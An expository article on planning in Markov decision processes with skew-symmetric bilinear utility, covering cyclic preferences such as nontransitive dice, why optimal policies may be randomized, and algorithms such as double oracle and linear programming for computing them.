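# Markov decision processes with skew-symmetric bilinear utility

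## How skew-symmetric bilinear utility compares lotteries

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of step-by-step choice under risk. An agent in some state picks an action, collects a reward, moves to a new state with a known probability, and then chooses again. Planning in an MDP usually means looking for the plan with the highest expected total reward, or the highest expected utility of that total. Skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility is a more general theory of preference. It assigns a number to each pair of gambles instead of each single gamble, so it can represent an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Germain Kreweras suggested the idea in 1961, and Peter Fishburn independently gave it axioms in *Nontransitive measurable utility* (1982). *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions*, a 2015 conference paper by Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues,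 applied the theory to plans in MDPs and proposed an algorithm for computing an optimal one. Gilbert's doctoral thesis, *Oracle-based Algorithms for Optimizing Sophisticated Decision Criteria* (2017), covers the same approach at greater length.

### From policies to lotteries

A finite-horizon MDP runs for a fixed number of steps. At each step, the agent knows its current state and chooses an action. The model specifies the probability of each possible next state and the reward for moving there. The process is "Markov" because these depend on the past only through the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Wealth is the total reward collected so far.

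A policy determines the probability of each possible level of final wealth. Decision theorists call a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery, so every policy induces a lottery over final wealth. An agent that cares only about its final wealth can compare two policies by comparing their lotteries.

One of Gilbert's examples is a game of up to three coin throws. Heads adds $4, tails wipes out the winnings and ends the game, and the player may quit before any throw. Throwing once and then quitting yields $4 with probability 1/2, planning for two throws yields $8 with probability 1/4, and planning for three yields $12 with probability 1/8. The expected winnings are $2, $2 and $1.50, so an agent that maximizes expected reward is indifferent between one throw and two. In the same MDP, an agent could instead rank two policies by which is more likely to win more money when two players follow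 them independently. This agent prefers one throw to two, because one throw finishes ahead with probability 3/8 and behind with probability 1/4.

### The axioms of expected utility

The standard rule is expected utility. It assigns a utility u(x) to each outcome x and scores a lottery p by the sum of p(x)u(x) over all outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from conditions on preference alone, which Fishburn (1988), in *Expected Utility*, states as three axioms:

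- **Ordering.** Strict preference never runs both ways between two lotteries, and both preference and indifference are transitive.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers p to q, it also prefers a mixture of p with any third lottery r to the same mixture of q with r.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers p to q and q to r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture of them is worse. No outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed.

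Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, use a coin toss to explain independence. Someone who prefers p to q should also prefer a coin toss between p and r to a coin toss between q and r, if the same coin decides both. The choice matters only when the coin does not land on r, and then the original preference applies.

Preferences satisfy the three axioms exactly when some function u represents them, and u is then unique up to a change of scale and zero point, as with degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit. Expected utility excludes cycles because it gives each lottery its own score. If lottery A scores higher than B, and B higher than C, then C cannot score higher than A. The same holds for any theory that scores lotteries one at a time.

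### Scoring pairs of lotteries

SSB utility starts from a function φ(x, y), which gives the signed intensity with which the agent prefers outcome x to outcome y. It extends to lotteries by

φ(p, q) = Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y),

where the sum runs over every pair of outcomes x and y. To read the formula, imagine drawing x from p and, independently, y from q: φ(p, q) is the average intensity over all such draws. The agent prefers p to q when φ(p, q) is above zero, prefers q when it is below zero, and is indifferent at zero.

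"Skew-symmetric" means that φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p), so reversing a comparison reverses its sign, and every lottery scores zero against itself. "Bilinear" means linear in each argument, so the score of an even mixture of p and r against any q is the average of the scores of p and r against q. The values of φ on sure outcomes therefore determine its values on all lotteries. In *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026) study how to allocate indivisible objects by lot, and use this fact to write each person's preferences as a square matrix with one row and one column per object.

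Fishburn's 1982 representation theorem shows that an SSB utility function can represent an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy continuity, dominance and symmetry.

Continuity, similar to the axiom of the same name above, requires that if the agent prefers p to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Dominance compares one lottery p with mixtures of two others, q and r. If the agent prefers p to q and finds p at least as good as r, then it prefers p to every mixture that gives both q and r positive probability. The same holds with the preferences reversed, and an agent indifferent between p and each of the two is indifferent between p and all their mixtures. Dominance keeps p fixed, which makes it much weaker than independence, where a third lottery is mixed into both sides of a comparison.

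The less familiar symmetry axiom applies when the agent prefers p to q, q to r and p to r, and is indifferent between q and an even mixture of p and r. Suppose that a lottery with probability λ of p and 1 − λ of r is as good as an even mixture of p and q. The axiom requires the same indifference to hold with p and r swapped, so a lottery with probability λ of r and 1 − λ of p must be as good as an even mixture of r and q. Fishburn explains that where no lottery is best or worst of all, continuity and dominance already yield a φ that has the right signs and is linear in its first argument. Symmetry makes it possible to choose φ so that the intensity of p over q is the negative of the intensity of q over p.

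These axioms include neither transitivity nor independence. The function φ is unique up to multiplication by a positive number. Unlike u, it can't be shifted by a constant, because that would move the point of indifference away from zero. The ratio of two intensities is therefore meaningful. However, "intensity" is an interpretation, since the axioms refer only to which lottery the agent prefers, not how strongly.

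### Three dice that beat one another in a circle

Gilbert illustrates the theory with Rowett's version of a set of dice first designed by Bradley Efron. Die A has faces 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4; die B has 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6; die C has 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5. Two players each choose a die from their own set and throw it, and the higher number wins. A player who wants only to win can set φ(x, y) to 1 when x is larger than y, to −1 when it is smaller and to 0 when they are equal. Then φ(p, q) is the probability that p beats q minus the probability that q beats p. Under this rule, called probabilistic dominance, the player prefers the lottery that is more likely to give the better outcome when both are drawn independently.

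Die A beats B only when A shows 4 and B shows 3, which has probability 5/6 × 5/6 = 25/36. B wins otherwise, with probability 11/36, so the intensity of A over B is 14/36. Die B beats C when B shows 6, or when B shows 3 and C shows 2. B therefore wins with probability 21/36 and loses with probability 15/36, an intensity of 6/36. Die C beats A when C shows 5, or when C shows 2 and A shows 1, which gives the same probabilities and an intensity of 6/36. So the player prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

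All three dice average 3.5, so a player who maximizes the expected number would be indifferent among them. In this example, the player ranks sure outcomes in the usual order, from 6 down to 1, and only the preferences over lotteries cycle. Brandl and Brandt call this the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox.

The cycle arises because the intensities are not additive. Under probabilistic dominance, 3 beats 2 by one unit and 2 beats 1 by one unit, but 3 also beats 1 by only one unit, whereas on a utility scale the difference would be two. Fishburn shows that, in general, SSB utility reduces to expected utility exactly when φ(p, q) + φ(q, r) + φ(r, p) is zero for every three lotteries. For the dice, this sum is 26/36.

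Independence fails here too. The player prefers A to B, but this preference reverses if both dice are mixed with C, so that each player throws the chosen die with probability 1/4 and C with probability 3/4. Expanding φ for the two mixtures gives 1/16 × 14/36 for the cases where A meets B, and 3/16 × (−12/36) for the cases where A meets C or C meets B, so the total is negative. The coin-toss argument for independence relied on one coin deciding both gambles, so that C always met C. SSB utility compares independent draws, in which C often meets A or B, so the common part no longer cancels.

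A triangle can show how expected utility differs from SSB utility. Its corners are three lotteries, the points inside are mixtures of them, and each line joins points that the agent finds equally good. Under expected utility the lines are straight and parallel, while under SSB utility they are straight but may converge. If they meet outside the triangle, preferences within it are transitive. If they meet inside, preferences cycle, and the agent prefers no other mixture to the one at the meeting point. The three dice have such a mixture.

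In Gilbert's MDP version of the dice example, the agent first decides whether to throw A and, if it declines, chooses between B and C. The three deterministic policies induce the three dice lotteries, so the agent's preferences over policies form the same cycle.

### Special cases

Several familiar decision rules correspond to particular choices of φ.

| Rule | φ(x, y) | The agent prefers the lottery with |
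|---|---|---|
| Expected value | x − y | the higher average outcome |
| Expected utility | u(x) − u(y) | the higher average utility |
| Threshold probability | 1 if only x reaches the target θ, −1 if only y does, 0 otherwise | the better chance of reaching θ |
| Probabilistic dominance | 1 if x > y, 0 if x = y, −1 if x < y | the better chance of giving the higher outcome |
| Weighted expected utility | u(x)w(y) − u(y)w(x) | the higher ratio of average u to average w |

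Expected value and threshold probability are forms of expected utility. For the threshold rule, u is 1 at or above the target and 0 below it. Probabilistic dominance is the only rule in the table that allows cycles. Blavatskyy (2006), in *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner*, derived this rule from solvability, convexity, symmetry and a less standard "fanning-in" axiom.

Weighted expected utility, which Chew Soo Hong developed, lies between expected utility and the full SSB theory in generality. It scores a lottery p by the ratio u(p)/w(p), where u(p) and w(p) are the averages of two functions u and w over the outcomes of p, and w is positive. If w is constant, the ratio reduces to expected utility. As in expected utility, each lottery has its own score, so preferences cannot cycle. *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles* (Nakamura, 2000) notes that adding transitivity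 of indifference to Fishburn's axioms forces strict preference to be transitive as well and reduces SSB utility to the weighted form.

Weighted expected utility gives up independence, and the best-known reason for doing so is a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put a version with modest sums to 95 respondents. Most preferred $3,000 for certain to $4,000 with probability 0.8, and most also preferred $4,000 with probability 0.2 to $3,000 with probability 0.25. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so independence requires the same preference in both. Under expected utility with u(0) = 0, the first choice implies that u(3,000) is more than 0.8 × u(4,000), and the second implies that it is less.

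Gilbert reproduces the pattern by rescaling the gains so that $4,000 becomes 1 and $3,000 becomes 0.75, and by setting u(x) = x² and w(x) = 1 − √x.

| Lottery | Average u | Average w | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 0.5625 | 0.1340 | 4.20 |
| $4,000 with probability 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.00 |
| $3,000 with probability 0.25 | 0.1406 | 0.7835 | 0.18 |
| $4,000 with probability 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

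The sure $3,000 narrowly wins the first comparison (φ ≈ 0.005), and the chance of $4,000 wins the second (φ ≈ 0.044). The difference comes from w, which is 1 for an outcome of nothing and falls to 0 at $4,000. In the first pair, only the gamble can end with nothing, which makes its denominator 50% larger than that of the sure sum. In the second pair, both lotteries probably end with nothing, so their denominators almost match and the lottery with the larger prize wins. The two functions illustrate that such preferences can be represented, but they were not estimated from the respondents' choices.

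Weighted expected utility cannot represent preference reversal, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a lower selling price on the one they chose. In Fishburn's example, a person prefers a 0.9 chance of $30 to a 0.3 chance of $100, yet would sell the first for $25 and the second for $27. If the person is indifferent between each gamble and its selling price, these preferences are intransitive. An SSB function can still represent them all, and Gilbert lists values of φ that do so, with an intensity of about 0.63 for the first gamble over the second.

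### The cost of specifying φ

This flexibility requires more information, because SSB utility needs a number for every pair of outcomes, while expected utility needs only one per outcome. Skew-symmetry halves the number of values to specify, but n outcomes still require n(n − 1)/2 intensities. An MDP with 100 possible levels of final wealth would require 4,950 of them, and Gilbert concedes that specifying so many may be prohibitive in some applications.

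Restricted forms of φ can be specified with fewer numbers. Probabilistic dominance needs only the order of the outcomes, and weighted expected utility needs two numbers per outcome. In 1989 Nakamura axiomatized another family, in which φ(x, y) = w(x)w(y)f(x − y). The function f measures how much a given difference in wealth matters, and w adjusts this for the levels at which the difference occurs. For 100 evenly spaced levels of wealth, this family takes 199 numbers, 100 for w and 99 for f at the possible positive differences. Unlike weighted expected utility, it does not require preferences to be transitive.

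## Why the best policy may have to be random

An agent with cyclic preferences cannot choose the policy it likes best, because it has no favorite. Whichever of the three dice it picks, it prefers one of the others. Planning with SSB utility therefore needs a definition of "best" that still works when preferences cycle.

### The minmax rule

Gilbert scores each policy by the strongest preference that the agent has for any rival over it, and selects the policy with the lowest score. Voting theorists know this minmax rule as the Simpson–Kramer method. In symbols, the rule picks a policy π that minimizes

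max φ(π′, π) over all policies π′,

where φ compares the lotteries that the two policies induce. The score is never below zero, because a policy counts among its own rivals and φ(π, π) = 0. If the score is exactly zero, the agent strictly prefers no other policy, and π is SSB-optimal.

No single die scores zero. Die A scores 6/36 because the agent prefers C to it by that much. Likewise, B scores 14/36 because of A, and C scores 6/36 because of B. The rule therefore ties A and C and ranks B last. Any ranking by scores is transitive, so it can't match the agent's cyclic preferences. This one ties A and C although the agent prefers C to A, and it ranks C above B although the agent prefers B to C.

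### Why an optimal policy exists

The agent can always achieve a score of zero once it is allowed to choose its policy at random. The proof uses a game in which two players each choose a policy without seeing the other's choice. If the first chooses π and the second π′, the second pays the first φ(π, π′). If that number is negative, the first pays the second its absolute value. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. It is also symmetric because both players have the same options and φ(π, π′) = −φ(π′, π).

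A finite-horizon MDP with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, even if a policy may depend on the full history. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game therefore has a value v if both players may randomize over their policies, meaning that the first player can guarantee an average of at least v and the second can prevent the first from averaging more. The game is symmetric, so the second player can also guarantee at least v. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, v = −v = 0.

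Hence some mixed policy π* guarantees the first player at least zero whatever the second player chooses, so φ(π*, π) ≥ 0 for every policy π. If both players use π*, neither can gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium. The second player is only a device for the proof, since the original problem has a single agent. Because φ is linear in each argument, the average payoff from drawing policies at random equals the agent's intensity of preference for the mixture. The guarantee therefore means that the agent likes π* at least as much as any other policy.

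Fishburn proved in 1984 that among all mixtures of a finite set of lotteries, there is always one that the agent finds at least as good as every other. *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility* (Gilbert and Spanjaard, 2017) applies this result to plans. Gilbert and colleagues had extended the game-theoretic analysis to finite-horizon MDPs in 2015.

### The best mixture of dice

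For the three dice, the optimal policy draws A with probability 3/13, B with probability 3/13 and C with probability 7/13. The weights follow from requiring the policy to tie with each die. Against A, it loses by 14/36 when it draws B and wins by 6/36 when it draws C, so C has to be 14/6 times as likely as B. Against C, it loses by 6/36 when it draws A and wins by 6/36 when it draws B, so A and B need equal weights. The table gives the contribution of each draw.

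| Rival | If the draw gives A | If it gives B | If it gives C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −42/468 | +42/468 | 0 |
| B | +42/468 | 0 | −42/468 | 0 |
| C | −18/468 | +18/468 | 0 | 0 |

The same calculation works for any three-way cycle and gives each option a weight proportional to the intensity between the other two. Here the intensities are 6/36 between B and C, 6/36 between C and A, and 14/36 between A and B, so the weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 3:3:7. In rock-paper-scissors, where all three intensities are equal, each option gets a third.

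With any other weights, at least one die would have an advantage over the mixture. The mixture only ties with each die, so the agent is indifferent between the mixture and, say, A. But the agent prefers C to A by 6/36, and it prefers no option to the mixture.

### One draw or several

A mixed policy selects one deterministic policy at random before the first step and keeps to it, while a randomized policy draws an action at random at each step. Collins and McNamara proved in 1998 that both kinds of policy can produce the same lotteries in a finite-horizon MDP, and Gilbert relies on their result.

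An agent can turn a mixed policy into an equivalent randomized one by taking each action with the probability that the mixed policy would take it, given that the agent has reached that point. In the sequential version of the dice problem, the agent can choose B or C only after declining A. The mixed policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities 3/13, 3/13 and 7/13, so the randomized policy throws A with probability 3/13 and declines it with probability 10/13. After declining, it throws B with probability 3/10 and C with probability 7/10.

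Conversely, an agent with a randomized policy could make all its random choices in advance, one for every situation that might arise, which amounts to picking a deterministic policy at random. But the number of deterministic policies it might pick can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, while the randomized policy needs only one probability for each action in each situation.

### Why backward induction fails

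The usual way to solve a finite-horizon MDP is backward induction, which settles the last choice first, then the one before it given that choice, and so on back to the start. The method relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from any point onward.

In the sequential dice problem, backward induction begins with the choice between B and C. The agent prefers B, so the method discards C. It then compares A with B, and the agent prefers A. The resulting policy is to throw A, although the agent prefers C to A. The method never compares C with A because it has already discarded C.

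The outcome also depends on the order of the choices. Suppose the agent can first take or decline B, and then choose between A and C if it declines. It would choose C over A at the second choice, so it takes B at the first because it prefers B to C. If C were offered first, it would end with C. In both cases, the agent takes the first die offered, although it prefers another die to that one.

Expected utility avoids this conflict between the optimal policy and the agent's later preferences because the last part of a plan has its own score, and raising that score raises the score of every plan that contains it. Under SSB utility, how well die C does depends on the die it is compared with, and the optimal policy takes C with probability 7/10 at a point where the agent, looking only at the two dice still available, prefers B.

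### Resolute and sophisticated agents

When Bellman's principle fails, what an agent does depends on how it treats its own future choices as well as on its preferences. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will prefer later, takes those later choices as fixed, and plans backward from them. A resolute agent compares whole plans at the start, chooses one, and carries it out even if it later prefers to deviate. An agent that maximizes expected utility fits both descriptions.

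The two kinds of agent can choose differently even without a cycle. Suppose an agent can either take $1,200 at once or enter a gamble that ends with nothing with probability 0.75. If the gamble doesn't end there, the agent chooses between $3,000 for certain and $4,000 with probability 0.8. Gilbert uses a tree of this shape, based on Allais's choices. To reproduce those choices, Gilbert and Spanjaard use u(x) = x² and w(x) = 1 − √x + x², with $4,000 again rescaled to 1. The added x² keeps w positive at $4,000, where the previous section's w is zero. Under these functions, the plans have the following scores.

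| Plan at the start | Overall lottery | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Enter, then try for $4,000 | $4,000 with probability 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Take the sure sum | $1,200 for certain | 0.17 |
| Enter, then take $3,000 | $3,000 with probability 0.25 | 0.15 |

The resolute agent enters and, if it survives, tries for $4,000. The sophisticated agent foresees that after surviving it would prefer the sure $3,000, so it rules out the resolute agent's plan and takes the $1,200, which it likes less. The best plan in this example is deterministic, but an agent must still be resolute to carry it out.

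Sophistication can do more harm when preferences are cyclic. In another of Gilbert's examples, an agent receives die A for free and may then swap it for B, then B for C, and finally C for A. Each swap earns it a payment ε, too small to change its preferences among the dice. At the last step it would rather keep C than swap it for A. Foreseeing this, it would keep B at the second step, and so it keeps A at the first. If it had accepted every swap, it would have ended with A and 3ε. A resolute agent would not settle for A alone, because it compares whole plans and prefers A with 3ε.

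Gilbert's optimal policies are for resolute agents. He calls the approach "dictatorship of the root", after the first node of a decision tree, and takes it from the philosopher Edward McClennen, who defended it in 1990. Gilbert also describes a compromise, which he leaves to future work, that treats each decision point as a separate self and looks for a plan that doesn't require too great a sacrifice from any of them.

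### Switching after the draw

One objection to randomizing is that the agent may want to change its choice after the draw. If it draws die A, it can still switch to C, which it prefers by 6/36. Whichever die it draws, it prefers another available die, so an agent that reconsiders will not throw the die it drew. In the sequential version, the conflict arises when the agent draws C at the second choice and would rather have B.

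The two imaginary players have no such problem. A player who faces the optimal mixture does equally well with every die, and so has no reason to exchange the one that came up. A is a bad draw against C, where C itself would do better, but against the mixture it is as good as any other die. The objection assumes that only the comparison against C matters after the draw.

Defenders of resolute choice deny this, since the agent chose the plan as a whole, including the draw. The dice example gives their reply some practical support. If the agent always swaps the die it drew for the one it prefers, A becomes C, B becomes A and C becomes B. It then throws A with probability 3/13, B with probability 7/13 and C with probability 3/13. Judged from the start, the agent prefers die A to this policy by 80/468, while the best single die loses by 78/468. Although each swap improves on the die in hand, always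 swapping is therefore slightly worse than choosing the best single die without a draw.

The economist Mark Machina defended agents that violate independence on similar grounds in 1989. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Her daughter wins the toss, and her son asks for another toss, pointing out that their mother prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat. She refuses because he has already had his chance. Machina argued that the objection wrongly treats risks the agent has already run as if they had never existed.

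His defense applies only partly to SSB utility. The mother strictly prefers the toss to either result, whereas an SSB agent that is indifferent between two outcomes is also indifferent between them and any mixture of the two. The draw among the dice has no value in itself that a later swap could destroy. The swap only makes the policy as a whole worse, which won't deter an agent that has stopped caring about the whole policy.

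Resolute choice also makes behavior depend on when planning began. An agent that faces B and C after declining A takes C with probability 7/10, but an agent with the same preferences that starts with only B and C always takes B. Consequentialist decision theorists, who hold that only the possible futures should matter, regard this as a mistake. The matter is simpler for a program that computes a policy once and then executes it, because it never reconsiders.

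### When a deterministic policy is enough

If one deterministic policy is at least as good as every other, linearity makes it at least as good as every mixture too, so randomness is unnecessary. This happens in the coin game from the previous section. Under probabilistic dominance, the agent prefers throwing once to not throwing at all (by 1/2), to planning for two throws (by 1/8) and to planning for three (by 5/16). Throwing once and quitting is therefore optimal, even though the same φ produces a cycle among the dice.

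Under expected utility, some deterministic policy is always optimal, because a mixture's score is an average of the scores of the policies in it and cannot exceed the highest of them. The same is true of weighted expected utility, which scores a policy by a ratio of two expected values. Mixing policies averages the numerators and the denominators separately, so the mixture's ratio lies between the lowest and highest ratios of its policies. Gilbert proves that under weighted expected utility, an optimal mixed policy mixes only deterministic policies that are themselves optimal.

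### The cost of forbidding randomness

Gilbert suspects that some decision makers would refuse to follow a randomized policy. For them, he looks for the deterministic policy with the lowest minmax score. In the dice example, that policy still loses to another by 6/36.

Restricting the choice to deterministic plans also makes planning much harder. Gilbert and Spanjaard studied decision trees, which are MDPs with a separate node for every sequence of choices and events. They proved that an algorithm can find an optimal randomized plan in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size. Finding the best deterministic plan is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. For weighted expected utility, both problems can be solved in polynomial time.

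The number of plans alone does not explain the difference. A tree with 341 two-way choices, five to a path and alternating with two-way chance events, has about 2.1 billion deterministic plans. Under expected utility, backward induction would still find the best one quickly. The hardness proof translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a decision tree. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

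The decision tree is built from n variables and m clauses. At the root, the agent can either enter the main part of the tree or stop and collect one of m rival outcomes, one for each clause. In the main part, chance picks one of the n variables with equal probability, and the agent declares it true or false. Each clause satisfied by that declaration is then the outcome with probability 1/m, and the remaining probability goes to a dummy outcome. A deterministic plan that enters the main part is therefore an assignment of truth values, and a clause is a possible outcome exactly when the assignment satisfies it.

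The function φ makes all clause outcomes equally good, the dummy included. Each rival outcome beats all of these by 1, except its own clause, which beats it by nm. If a plan satisfies a clause, it yields that clause with probability at least 1/(nm), so its intensity over the matching rival is at least

nm × 1/(nm) − (1 − 1/(nm)) = 1/(nm),

which is positive. With four variables and three clauses, for example, the margin is at least 1/12. If a plan misses a clause, the matching rival beats it by 1.

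A plan that satisfies every clause therefore beats all the rivals and ties with every other assignment, which gives it a minmax score of zero. If no assignment satisfies every clause, no deterministic plan scores zero, because every assignment loses to some rival and every rival loses to some assignment. An algorithm that found the best deterministic plan would therefore solve 3-SAT. Any other rule that picks a plan at least as good as all the others, whenever one exists, would also solve 3-SAT, so the difficulty is not specific to the minmax rule.

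This φ contains cycles among sure outcomes, which might seem artificial. Gilbert and Spanjaard therefore replace each outcome with a small lottery over numbers and show that the proof still works under probabilistic dominance, where the agent prefers larger numbers to smaller ones. Decision trees are a special case of finite-horizon MDPs, so finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard for these MDPs too.

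## How an optimal policy is computed

With only three dice, finding the optimal mixture takes a few lines of arithmetic. For larger problems, LaValle and Fishburn (*Decision Analysis under States-Additive SSB Preferences*, 1987) showed that linear programming finds the best choice under a special case of SSB utility, provided the analyst first writes the decision as a table of complete plans. Linear programming is a standard way to maximize or minimize a linear quantity under linear constraints.

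Most MDPs have too many policies for such a table. With ten states, two actions in each and five steps, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, about 1.1 quadrillion, even counting only those that ignore the past. Gilbert avoids the table by repeatedly solving an easier problem, which is to find the policy that the agent most prefers to a given policy.

### Adding wealth to the state

An agent that cares about its final wealth may need to know how much it has already collected. In one of Gilbert's examples, the agent wants to finish with at least 11. It first receives 2 or 5 with equal probability and then chooses between two actions. The safer action pays 7 with probability 0.6 and 4 otherwise, and the riskier one pays 9 or nothing with equal probability.

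| Wealth before the choice | Chance of reaching 11 with the safer action | Chance with the riskier action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A policy that ignores wealth reaches the target with probability 0.3 if it always takes the safer action and 0.5 if it always takes the riskier one. Mixing the two gives a probability in between. A policy that takes the riskier action when wealth is 2 and the safer one when wealth is 5 reaches the target with probability 0.55. Tracking wealth helps because the agent judges the total, so the value of another 7 depends on how much it already has. Cyclic preferences are not involved here, since the target rule is a form of expected utility.

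Gilbert therefore replaces each state with pairs of a state and a wealth level. In this augmented MDP, the state where the agent makes the choice above becomes two states, one with wealth 2 and one with wealth 5. The agent can ignore the rest of its history, because Collins and McNamara showed that policies based on the current step, state and wealth can produce every lottery that more complicated policies can.

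The augmented MDP can be much larger than the original. If rewards are whole numbers between −U and U, the total after T steps lies between −TU and TU, so there are at most 2TU + 1 levels of wealth. With U = 10 and T = 20, that is at most 401 levels. But if an agent can accept or decline an offer that starts at $1 and doubles at each of 20 steps, it can finish with any whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,048,575.

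### Finding a best response

A best response to a fixed policy is the policy that the agent most strongly prefers to it. Finding one is an ordinary planning problem in which the only reward comes at the last step. That reward is φ(x, q), where x is the agent's final wealth and q is the lottery that the fixed policy induces. Because φ is linear in its first argument, the expected reward of any policy equals the intensity with which the agent prefers that policy to the fixed one. Backward induction in the augmented MDP then finds a deterministic policy with the highest expected reward.

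In the sequential dice problem, suppose the fixed policy throws die A, which shows 1 with probability 1/6 and 4 with probability 5/6. Probabilistic dominance then gives the following final rewards.

| Number thrown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward against A | −5/6 | −4/6 | −4/6 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |

Die B shows 3 with probability 5/6 and 6 with probability 1/6, so its expected reward against die A is −14/36. Die C shows 2 or 5 with equal probability, and its expected reward against A is 6/36. Die A earns zero against itself. Backward induction therefore picks C over B at the second choice and then C over A, so C is the best response to A.

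Backward induction failed on this problem when it compared B and C with each other. Here it compares each die with A, so B and C get separate scores, and C's is higher.

### The double oracle method

One best response does not solve the problem, because the agent may prefer yet another policy to it. The double oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003 for two-player games, builds up a short list of policies until their best mixture has no superior. An "oracle" here is a procedure that answers one kind of question, in this case what the best response is. The original method needs an oracle for each player, but the game between policies is symmetric, so Gilbert and colleagues needed only one. Their version repeats three steps:

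1. Find the optimal mixture of the policies on the list, using linear programming on the small table of their intensities.
2. Compute a best response to that mixture, allowing every policy in the MDP.
3. If the agent prefers the best response to the mixture, add it to the list and repeat. Otherwise, stop.

Starting with die A, the method takes three rounds.

| Policies on the list | Optimal mixture of these | Best response | Intensity over the mixture |
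|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | C | 6/36 |
| A, C | C | B | 6/36 |
| A, B, C | 3/13 A, 3/13 B, 7/13 C | any of the three | 0 |

The last mixture is the optimal one described in the previous section. The method always ends because each round before the last adds a new deterministic policy, and there are finitely many of these. The last column is also the minmax score of the current mixture, so a user who stops early knows how far the result is from optimal.

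The dice problem has only three deterministic policies, and the method lists them all. On larger problems, the method saves work if the optimal mixture uses few policies and the best responses lead to them quickly.

### A single linear program

Gilbert also gives a linear program that solves the whole problem at once. Some of its variables are the probabilities that the agent reaches each augmented state at each step and takes each action there. Linear equations require the probability of reaching a state to equal the total probability of all the ways into it. The other variables are the values that backward induction would assign to each state when computing a best response. Solving the program gives the probabilities that minimize the value of the best response.

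For the dice, let a, b and c be the probabilities of throwing A, B and C. The program minimizes the largest of

(14b − 6c)/36, (6c − 14a)/36 and (6a − 6b)/36,

which are the intensities of A, B and C over the mixture. The minimum is zero, at a = b = 3/13 and c = 7/13. In a larger MDP, dividing the probability of taking an action in a state by the probability of being in that state gives the randomized policy.

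If all rewards are whole numbers, the size of this program is polynomial in the number of steps, states and actions and in the largest reward, U. The resulting time bound is called pseudo-polynomial because it depends on the value of U, not its number of digits. One more digit in the rewards can make the program ten times as large. In decision trees, wealth adds no states, so the bound is truly polynomial.

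### Speed in practice and in the worst case

The double oracle method is not guaranteed to run in polynomial time, but it was much faster in Gilbert's tests on random decision trees under probabilistic dominance. With 1,365 decision points, the linear program took 54 seconds on average and the double oracle method 0.16 seconds. With 21,845 decision points, the double oracle method took 23 seconds and a variant took 2 seconds. The variant runs the linear program only on the part of the tree that the listed plans can reach. It runs in polynomial time, because each round before the last adds at least one node to that part.

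*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves that the standard method can need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the size of the game. In one of its examples, two players each name a whole number from a fixed range. The player with the higher number wins one point, or two if it is higher by exactly one. The best reply to any number is the next one up, so the method moves up one number at a time.

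An SSB agent can face the same game in the MDP with doubling offers. Let φ be 2 when one outcome is exactly one dollar higher than the other, and 1 when it is more than one dollar higher. If the method starts with the policy that declines every offer, it adds 1,048,575 more policies before it finds the optimal one, which accepts every offer. But the augmented MDP also has more than a million states, so this example does not show that the linear program would be faster. Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice the double oracle method usually reaches strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games.

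Weighted expected utility allows a simpler method, which Werner Dinkelbach devised in 1967 for maximizing ratios. It starts with a guess λ for the best ratio of average u to average w and finds the plan with the highest expected value of u − λw. It then replaces λ with that plan's ratio and repeats until the ratio stops rising. Gilbert found that the method took fewer than four repetitions on average and less than a second on trees with 349,525 decision points.

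### Playing "Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?"

Gilbert's main test of the double oracle method on MDPs uses a television quiz. A contestant faces up to 15 questions of increasing difficulty and may stop before any of them and keep the winnings. A wrong answer ends the game and reduces the winnings to the last guaranteed sum, which is €1,800 after question 5 and €9,000 after question 10. The contestant can use each of three lifelines once: removing two wrong answers (50:50), phoning a friend and asking the audience.

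The test uses two models that Perea and Puerto fitted to the 2003 Spanish version of the show. In the simpler one, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the question number and the lifelines used. The other also represents how many of the four answers the contestant considers possible. Gilbert computed optimal policies under four rules: expected winnings, probabilistic dominance, the probability of winning at least €2,700, and a risk-averse rule with φ(x, y) = (x − y)/(x + y + 1)^(2/3). The policies for the simpler model are short enough to list.

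| Rule | Probability of the plan | 50:50 | Friend | Audience | Stops before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected winnings | 1 | question 9 | question 10 | question 12 | question 13 |
| Probabilistic dominance | 0.54 | question 4 | question 5 | question 5 | question 8 |
| | 0.39 | question 4 | question 5 | question 8 | question 9 |
| | 0.07 | question 4 | question 5 | question 7 | question 8 |
| Risk-averse | 1 | question 4 | question 5 | question 5 | question 12 |
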